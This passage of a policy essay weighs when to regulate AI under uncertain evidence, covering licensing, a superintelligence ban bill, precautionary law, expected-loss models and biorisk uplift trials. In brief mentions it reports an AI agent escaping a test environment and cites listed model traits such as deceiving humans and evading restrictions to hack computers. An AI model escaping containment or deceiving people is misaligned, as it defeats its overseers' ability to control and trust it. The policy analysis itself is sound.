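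Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that developers might avoid large jumps in ability from one generation of models to the next. Smaller jumps would make it easier to base rules on evidence, because experience with one model is a better guide to its successor when the two are similar.

Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and colleagues developed the burden of proof further in a 2024 paper on "affirmative safety". They proposed that developers of high-risk systems should have to make a positive case that their activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, its internal workings and how the company trained it. It would also cover the organisation, including its security and emergency readiness. Passing a list of tests would not be enough unless the tests together supported a good argument that the risks were below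 the limits.

The science may be too immature for anyone to make such a case well. A drug company can run a trial and count how many patients recover, but an AI developer has no comparable way to measure whether a model will misbehave in circumstances nobody has tried. If the regulator sets a demanding standard, the licence may amount to a ban, and if it accepts whatever the best companies can offer, the licence may certify models as safe when nobody knows that they are. Lofgren treated immature tests as a reason not to regulate, while supporters of licensing treat them as a reason not to build the model yet. More information about the tests would not settle this, because the two sides disagree about who should bear the consequences of ignorance.

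### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks earlier, the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had used a wider definition that also covered systems that matched human performance or that someone could easily modify to do so.

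The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

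Sanders argues that if the AI industry's own leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. His argument doesn't depend on a probability. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who supports the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". If the worst outcome is permanent and a society can avoid the risk by not building superintelligence, it may not need to know how likely that outcome is.

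The bill reaches much further than that argument, however. It also prohibits systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. There are six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
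- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Existing models may already have some of these traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill's sponsors said in September that today's models could automate research and get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also a listed trait. If so, the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use. Some supporters may want that, but it requires a different argument from one about machines more capable than people.

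The list resembles the capability thresholds in company policies, except that the response is always prohibition. A company that found a dangerous ability could not keep the model under strong security to study it, because possessing it would be illegal. The company would also have a strong reason not to look for such abilities.

Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He said on a podcast in November that it might win some Republican votes. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A skinny bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term that the existing bill uses once and never defines, according to Reason. Developers already use AI to write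 code and run experiments, so Congress would have to decide how much of this work a person must do.

Many opponents of a domestic ban argue that China would continue development. The bill tells the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and Sanders compares the task to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Some allies also think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

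### What older law requires of precaution

Governments developed rules for regulating uncertain dangers long before AI. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty about a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, but it gives little guidance on how far those measures should go.

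The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires officials to identify a potentially dangerous effect and carry out as complete a scientific evaluation as they can, noting the uncertainty at each stage, before they invoke the principle. The principle applies if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Politicians then decide what level of risk is acceptable. They may do nothing, or fund research instead of passing a law.

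If officials act, the measure must be proportionate to the government's chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike and be consistent with how the government handles comparable risks. Officials must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, including effects that cannot be expressed in money. They must review the measure as the science develops, and they may make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

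The European Commission gives some support to licences and bans but does not endorse them in general. It accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response to a risk, but warns that a ban will not always be proportionate. It notes that countries already reverse the burden of proof for products that need approval before sale, because they treat these as dangerous until companies do the work to show otherwise. Where approval is not required, a government may place the burden on the producer in a particular case but cannot make this a general rule.

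International trade law handles thin evidence in a similar way. A World Trade Organization agreement covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease. Its general rule, in the text published by the FAO, the UN's food agency, is that a country may not maintain such a measure without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures. A country that relies on it must meet four conditions:

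- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the measure reflects the pertinent information that is available;
- the country seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

The available information need not be a precise estimate of probability, since a risk assessment can include facts that nobody can quantify. Evidence that once seemed sufficient can also become insufficient. In 2008, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that new findings may cast doubt on an established conclusion. This would matter for AI, because a new training method could undermine tests that regulators had relied on for years.

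The main weakness of provisional rules is that they can last indefinitely. The European Commission takes "provisional" to refer to the state of scientific knowledge, with no time limit. In 2003, the European Union reclassified its ban on five growth hormones in cattle as provisional, and the ban was still in force more than twenty years later. A government that likes a provisional rule has little reason to look hard for evidence that would justify ending it.

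### A provisional rule for AI

A legislature could borrow the structure of the Commission's guidance and the food agreement to regulate AI, though neither was written for that purpose. One danger, for example, is that a model could guide someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon. A rule to address this danger would begin with a public assessment of the evidence on both sides and of what is still unknown.

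If that assessment could not show that a model was well below the dangerous level, the interim measure would require its developer to apply safeguards like those Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4. The same duty would apply to any model with similar abilities, whether a large American company or a foreign start-up had built it. The legislature would have to weigh the drawbacks. Classifiers make a model more expensive to run and sometimes obstruct legitimate biologists. The burden would be much greater for open-weight developers, because users can strip out safeguards, so the rule would in practice stop these developers from publishing the weights of any model it covered.

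Most AI bills lack a duty to seek evidence. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could use the money to commission uplift trials from independent researchers, who would have to publish the results even when they found no effect. At fixed intervals, perhaps every twelve months, the regulator would have to keep, tighten or withdraw the measure and explain why. It should also say at the outset which results would lead it to relax the rule. Article 5.7 does not require this, but without it a regulator could keep a useless rule indefinitely by saying that more research is needed.

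The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is also provisional, but it would end once the new department had staff and rules, regardless of what researchers had learned about the danger by then. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it, whatever researchers found about safety.

The comparison with food is limited because a hormone stays the same while scientists study it, whereas developers replace a frontier model within months. By the time a slow trial settled whether one model was dangerous, the regulator might need to know about the next. The fund would therefore have to pay for some quick tests as well as careful ones.

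### Precaution in both directions

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who must avoid anything that might cause serious harm can neither approve a new drug, which might injure patients, nor withhold it, since patients might die without it. Sunstein believes people think the principle tells them what to do because they notice some risks and overlook others.

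Precautions against AI risk can also cause harm. A pause in AI development might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay a treatment that would have saved many lives. The limits on American models that hindered Hugging Face's defence in July 2026 were a precaution. Anyone who defends a restriction as "better safe than sorry" still has to explain why it is the safe choice.

Sunstein's objection is much weaker against the law than against the slogan. The Commission requires officials to compare the costs of acting with those of not acting, which is most of what Sunstein wants. The objection is also fairly weak against rules that only produce evidence, since an unnecessary incident report is unlikely to cause any deaths.

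Sunstein still saw a place for precaution and proposed a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. He thought that in such cases it can make sense to choose the option whose worst plausible outcome is least bad, while also weighing what would be lost by choosing it.

Frontier AI seems to fit the description. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience because they think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Under Sunstein's principle, the same ignorance could justify precaution, provided that the catastrophe is plausible enough to consider. Without that proviso, anyone could block any technology by imagining a terrible enough outcome. The comparison also has to include the worst outcomes of a ban, such as a less careful government building the system first.

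### How often the alarm was false

Another test of precaution is how often governments have acted on early warnings that turned out to be wrong. In the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases from the literature that other writers had called false alarms. They concluded that only four were mistaken regulation: the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and measures against a maize disease. Most of the others were real risks, questions that science had not settled, or alarms that no regulator had acted on.

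Nobody knows what share of all precautionary rules was mistaken. The review can't support a figure of less than 5%, because its 88 cases were alleged false alarms, not a sample of all such rules. Critics of precaution had picked the cases, so the list would be expected to contain unusually many genuine errors, and the low count is embarrassing for them. However, the review did not count unsettled cases as errors, although some may prove to be. A rule can also respond to a real risk and still cost far more than it is worth.

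The four mistakes did some harm. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine probably gave a small number of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. But the authorities could stop the programme within months, and it was clear that the epidemic had not arrived.

Mistaken bans are harder to detect because they prevent the experience that would expose the mistake. The United States dropped saccharin's warning label in 2000, largely because scientists had been able to keep studying it and found that the way it caused tumours in rats did not apply to people. If every country obeyed a ban on superintelligence, researchers could still study weaker systems, but they could not observe whether superintelligence would have been safe.

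## When does waiting for better evidence pay?

Comparing the two possible mistakes in the evidence dilemma, acting too early and waiting too long, takes seven quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the risk is severe;
- *H*, the harm a severe risk would do;
- *C*, the cost of the rule, including any benefits people lose because of it;
- *e*, the share of the harm that the rule would prevent;
- *q*, the chance that a severe risk does its harm before a later rule could take effect;
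- *s*, the chance that evidence reveals a severe risk in time, if the harm has not come first;
- *f*, the chance of a false alarm, in which evidence wrongly suggests that the risk is severe.

If the government acts now, it pays for the rule whatever happens, and it still suffers the part of the harm that the rule can't prevent. Its expected loss, meaning the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood, is:

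C + p(1 − e)H

If it waits, several things can happen. A severe risk may do its full harm before any rule applies. If it doesn't, the evidence may reveal the danger in time, and the government then pays for the rule and suffers only the remaining harm. The evidence may also miss the danger, and the full harm follows. If the risk was never severe, the government loses nothing unless a false alarm leads it to adopt the rule anyway. The expected loss from waiting is therefore:

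p[qH + (1 − q)(s(C + (1 − e)H) + (1 − s)H)] + (1 − p)fC

Suppose that *p* is 0.05, *H* is 1,000, *C* is 20, *e* is 0.8, *s* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk. Acting now costs a certain 20 plus an average of 10 for the harm that regulation fails to prevent, for a total of 30. Never regulating would cost an average of 50. If *q* is 0.1, waiting costs 27.3 on average, which is slightly better than acting now. If *q* is 0.3, waiting costs 32.8, which is worse. Waiting and acting now cost the same when *q* is close to 0.2.

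Now suppose *q* is 0.1 but the evidence is poorer, so *s* is only 0.5. Waiting then costs 34.4, which is more than acting now. But the government could instead start with a rule that only gathers evidence. If that rule costs 1 and raises *s* back to 0.7, the total cost is 28.3, which is lower than the cost of either acting now or simply waiting.

### What each position has to assume

The two formulas reduce to a simpler test. Let *r* stand for (1 − q)s, the chance that the government catches a severe risk in time. Waiting is better if:

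peH(1 − r) < C[1 − pr − (1 − p)f]

The left side is the harm that an early rule would prevent but a waiting government would not. The right side is the cost of the rule multiplied by the chance that a waiting government never adopts it. In the example, waiting is better only if *r* is above about 0.56. Someone who wants to wait therefore has to believe either that the government is more likely than not to notice a severe danger and get a rule into force before the harm occurs, or that the danger is considerably less probable than 5%.

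The answer also depends heavily on some of the other numbers. Each row of this table changes one number in the original example, with *q* at 0.1.

| Change | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 27.3 |
| The chance of a severe risk is 1% | 22 | 7.1 |
| The chance of a severe risk is 10% | 40 | 52.7 |
| The rule costs half as much | 20 | 26.1 |

A low *p* and a high *C* strengthen the case for regulating only demonstrated harms. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even value of *p* is just under 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe to within even a factor of ten, and if they are right, this calculation can't show whether to act or wait. They prefer a policy of resilience, which reduces *H* and so helps whatever *p* is. Sunstein's principle for catastrophes is another response to not knowing the probability.

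Disclosure raises *s* at a low cost, so the case for it is strongest where a severe risk would otherwise stay hidden. If-then commitments mainly reduce *q*, because a rule that already exists can bind as soon as a test triggers it, without months of negotiation. A high *q*, a high *H* and a low *s* strengthen the case for acting before the evidence is complete. A cheap rule can be worth adopting immediately even when an expensive rule against the same danger is not, so whether to "regulate AI" now depends on the rule.

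In this calculation, more frequent false alarms (a higher *f*) make waiting less useful, even though people often cite them as a reason to wait. Waiting helps by letting a government avoid unnecessary rules, and a government that often mistakes harmless signs for dangerous ones will adopt many of those rules anyway.

### When the later rule is better or worse

The calculation assumes that a later rule would cost the same and work as well as an early one. Amodei's main argument for waiting is that a later rule would be much better, because legislators would know what to target. If waiting raises *e* from 0.8 to 0.9 and halves the cost of the rule, it is narrowly the better choice even when *q* is 0.3, with a cost of 29.1.

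Delay can also make a rule less effective. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best at the start, when officials know least. By the time they understand the disease, it may have spread too far for closures to help. Publishing a dangerous model's weights could similarly make later rules less effective. If waiting reduced *e* to 0.5, the cost of waiting at *q* = 0.1 would rise to 36.8, well above the cost of acting now.

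Waiting for better evidence can also leave a government with less political power to act on it. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group, because an industry grows while the government is deciding what to do about it. A company with a few hundred employees may be unable to block a bill that it could defeat once it has become one of the largest firms in the country.

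The calculation also treats a 5% chance of losing 1,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 50, though most people would pay more than 50 to avoid the gamble. It leaves out who bears the loss and how companies might change their behaviour because they expect a rule. It also includes only one government decision, when in practice a government can act in stages or change its mind.

### Choices that are hard to undo

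Economists studied this last problem in the 1970s, when governments were deciding whether to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that the usual comparison of average costs and benefits leads to too much building. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. The government could still build the road a year later if it waited, but it couldn't bring back the forest after building.

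Suppose a road is worth 16, and the forest in its way is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing. The forest is worth 15 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the road. Now suppose a year of study would show what the forest is worth, and a year's delay would reduce the value of the road by 1. If the planner waits, half the time she keeps a forest worth 30, and half the time she builds a road worth 15. The average is 22.5, much better than 16, so she should prefer to wait even if she doesn't dislike risk.

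The extra value of waiting is called option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the choice is hard to reverse, and the decision-maker could learn something before choosing. If nobody would study the forest, the planner would gain nothing by waiting.

With AI, both sides can use this argument, because they disagree about which choice is irreversible. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, and so is a catastrophe. On this view, the government should restrict AI now and keep the option of permitting it later. But rules have irreversible costs too. The OECD notes that policy costs can be as hard to recover as environmental losses, for example when people invest in equipment that has only one use. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental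 Economics* (Fisher, 1997) connects the forest argument with the theory of business investment, in which a firm has a reason to delay spending money it can't recover. If the legislature repeals an AI law, a company can't recover what it spent on a compliance system, and a start-up that closed because of the law usually won't reopen.

A country that delays a useful technology by a year loses a year of benefits but keeps most of the later ones, whereas a catastrophe could remove all of them. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for precaution against the largest harms than against ordinary ones. It is also a reason to favour rules that a government can easily withdraw.

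However, the value of being able to repeal a rule depends on the grounds for repeal. In the first example, the expected loss is 30 from acting now and 27.3 from waiting. Suppose the government acts now but can repeal the rule halfway through and save half its cost. If it repeals whenever no danger has appeared, the expected loss rises to 32.1, because some of the dangers are real but hidden. Suppose instead that it repeals only on positive evidence of safety, that this evidence is never mistaken, and that researchers find it in half of the cases where the risk isn't severe. The expected loss then falls to about 25, less than that of waiting. An automatic expiry date resembles the first policy, unless the legislature looks for evidence of safety before it lets the rule lapse.

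Climate economists also weigh irreversible damage against irreversible spending. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be close. The studies it cites generally find that irreversible damage matters more under realistic assumptions, which supports an early carbon tax. With AI, both learning and damage may be fast, so the climate result does not settle whether regulators should wait.

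*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility justifies caution in more situations than economists had generally recognised, but that it may not when people are very unwilling to consume less in one period in order to consume more in another.

### How fast should society adopt AI?

Most economic models of AI and timing are about how quickly society should adopt the technology while still learning about the danger. In these models, waiting means delaying the use of AI, whereas in the calculation above it meant delaying a rule. The two are nearly opposites, because a government usually needs a rule to make companies wait.

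The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman present the best-known model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt it when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is at that moment, how likely the industry is to get stuck, and how much it would lose from then on.

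The model implies that adoption should be gradual, starting in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as the years pass without one. In the paper's example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology would then be stuck with damage of between one and five times their output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

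Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. One reason is that they assume the damage grows with the technology's abilities. The other is that most of the benefits of a fast-improving technology lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output gained, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

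Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. If that is impractical, a government can do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it seems safer. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, one of which is that the regulator already knows roughly how large the damage would be. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a regulator who greatly overestimates it, which in this model leads to a delay far longer than the danger justifies. The model also covers only the use of AI, not its development, so it leaves out dangers that arise before release, as in the breach of Hugging Face.

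The most important assumption is that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, however few industries use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms are discovered only through real use. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but would do damage of 3 in each period if AI is harmful, which has a 40% chance. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. Society can then drop AI if it is harmful and otherwise gain 1 in the second period. That adds 0.6 on average, so full adoption is worthwhile. If society couldn't drop AI afterwards, it would lose 0.2 on average in each period, and full adoption would be a mistake. Gans finds that even when adoption can't be reversed, a slightly pessimistic planner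 may do best to adopt AI on a small scale to learn.

This disagreement is much older than AI. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's argument for preserving land assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone built on it. If building is the only way to learn, a planner who waits learns nothing. For AI, the right assumption probably depends on the danger. Laboratory tests can show whether a model knows how to make a pathogen, but only wide use showed how people become emotionally attached to chatbots. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for harms that are frequent, visible and small enough to correct, and weakest for a catastrophe, which would have to happen before it settled the question.

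### Speed limits, trials and deadlines

The more recent *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, the regulator knows less than the company, and the company gains more than society if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. A company may scale up more slowly than the cap allows to keep the option of stopping if bad news comes, and society benefits from that option too.

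They also prove that, among the rules offering this guarantee, a speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. This matters because companies may ignore a rule they expect the regulator to drop. Their work is probably the closest thing in economics to a formal argument for tying AI rules to evidence. But Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it.

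They now think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models was premature, because people learned a great deal from larger models without significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the breach of Hugging Face. A good outcome is also weak evidence that a decision was wise. In the example with a 5% risk, waiting turns out well at least 95% of the time, even in the versions where acting was the better choice.

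Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must try it in a sandbox, a restricted trial. After the trial, the regulator uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what each of them believes. The policy works only if the trial is much safer than a release. OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment in July, so a regulator can't assume that trials of the most capable systems are that safe.

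Extra time is also worth little if nobody uses it well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who makes two promises about a leading AI company: the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below about 1%, and no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

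The numbers in Gan's example come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without new safety research, the riskiest model would exceed the ceiling by a factor of 57, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take at least 17 months, even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. Development would normally take 18 months, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research were half as productive as the example assumes, the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

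One policy that can keep both is to do safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. This is possible because the company's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it has four times as much and can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. At the lowest productivity for which this policy works, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. A reader who doubts the forecasters' 75% should doubt the other results too. But the argument about unused time doesn't depend on that figure, because existing models remain just as dangerous, and for longer, if nobody does safety research during a pause.

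### What a quiet record can prove

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster only slightly lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous. With their numbers, that chance falls from 20% to about 19% after one year and to about 8% after twenty.

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge a record with no accidents. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. This is because, if the chance of an event in each trial is *x*, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *x* is about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned to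 observe 1,250 patients. If none had suffered liver damage, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.4 in every 1,000.

If we treat each day with advanced AI as a trial, 1,000 days without a catastrophe give an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 per day, or about one catastrophe a year. This doesn't mean that a yearly catastrophe is likely, and there may be other good reasons to think the rate is far lower, but the record alone can't rule out a rate that high. Lowering the limit to a 1% chance per year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

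Counting conversations instead of days doesn't lower the upper limit on catastrophes per year, though it makes the record look more impressive. If people have a billion conversations with a model and none leads to catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk per conversation is 3 in a billion. If they have another billion the following year, the limit for that year is still about three catastrophes.

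The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. A new and more capable model breaks this assumption, so strictly speaking the count starts again. For a model that has been in use for 90 days without a catastrophe, the rule gives an upper limit of about 12 catastrophes a year. That would be absurd as a forecast, but it shows how little 90 days can prove. In practice, a new model resembles its predecessor, so some of the old record still applies.

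Finally, the record of accidents is only as good as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no harmful events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients were followed, and for how long. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but the smaller failures that might warn of one are easy to miss. Almost all the evidence that arrives in time to prevent a catastrophe has to come from these failures, tests and controlled trials, so the chance of catching a severe risk depends on how reliable those sources are.

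## How strong is the evidence about misuse?

The most careful evidence on biological weapons comes from an eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block responses about dangerous biology. Everyone worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions.

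The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

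The trial was too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled the trial's five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but AI could have doubled a novice's chances without the trial detecting it.

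On the ladder of rules, this result supports outside testing, because a realistic trial revealed something that exam-style tests had not. The result isn't strong enough by itself to justify required safeguards, and it is too imprecise to justify dropping existing ones.

### What the trial means for later models

AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to one of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026). Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and the results came out six months after it ended. By December 2026, the models tested were well over a year old.

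Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. Errors in DNA sequences were one of the main things that held participants back, and newer tools built for biology make fewer of them. Users may also become more skilled at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. But the trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, who would have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory.

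The more durable finding is that about 7% of novices can complete the core tasks with the internet alone. Experts had disagreed widely about this number, and later trials can now measure AI's effect against it. The METR author suggests running such trials about twice a year, testing several models together, and relying on quicker tests in between. He accepts that this works only when a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which rules out models whose weights are already public. He also thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop.

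### Tests on a screen

AI makes a much larger difference when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The plausible range, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, which would mean no difference. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the two could be compared. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

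Trials of planning fall somewhere in between. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial of Claude Opus 4, the model multiplied scores by about two and a half, which fits the company's estimate that AI might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in some areas. A doubling is also well within the laboratory trial's plausible range, though a tripling is just outside it. But a better plan does not necessarily give someone a better chance of carrying it out.

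Companies have also begun to compare their models with other models instead of with a search engine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam, a model from November 2026, helped a novice plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus more than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. The trial covered a single pathogen, and its result was not statistically significant. This comparison applies the marginal-risk standard in its most literal form, so if Kimi K3 already gave dangerous help, Beam could give just as much and still appear to add no risk.

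These results also support outside testing, especially because developers run most of the planning trials themselves. They would justify requiring safeguards only if the law placed the burden of doubt on the developer, as Anthropic's own policy did in 2025.

The gap between performance on screen and in the laboratory is more reassuring if practical skills are hard to learn without a teacher. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments have overstated this barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Chemistry requires different skills from virology, but the laboratory trial gives their argument some support. More than half of the novices learned to grow human cells without AI, which experts had expected to be hard because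 people usually learn it from a mentor. The other two core tasks, however, proved harder than expected.

### What the forecasters got wrong

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

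The respondents expected AI to reach such abilities by about 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that AI reached some of them within months of the survey. OpenAI's o3 model could already match the virologists.

The experts' answers implied that the risk should then have been about 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed a different group, before the results of the laboratory trial came out, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of disaster. Perhaps the experts in the earlier survey had overestimated how much the virology test mattered, or perhaps people stopped taking it seriously once a model had passed.

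The later survey covered 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the respondents' predictions with the laboratory results.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
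| Median forecast of superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast of virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the two surveys, forecasters expected AI to pass the tests later than it did and to help beginners with lab work more than it did. A government that relied on these forecasts would have been late to respond to the models' progress and would have overestimated the risk from beginners using them.

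Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved much closer together.

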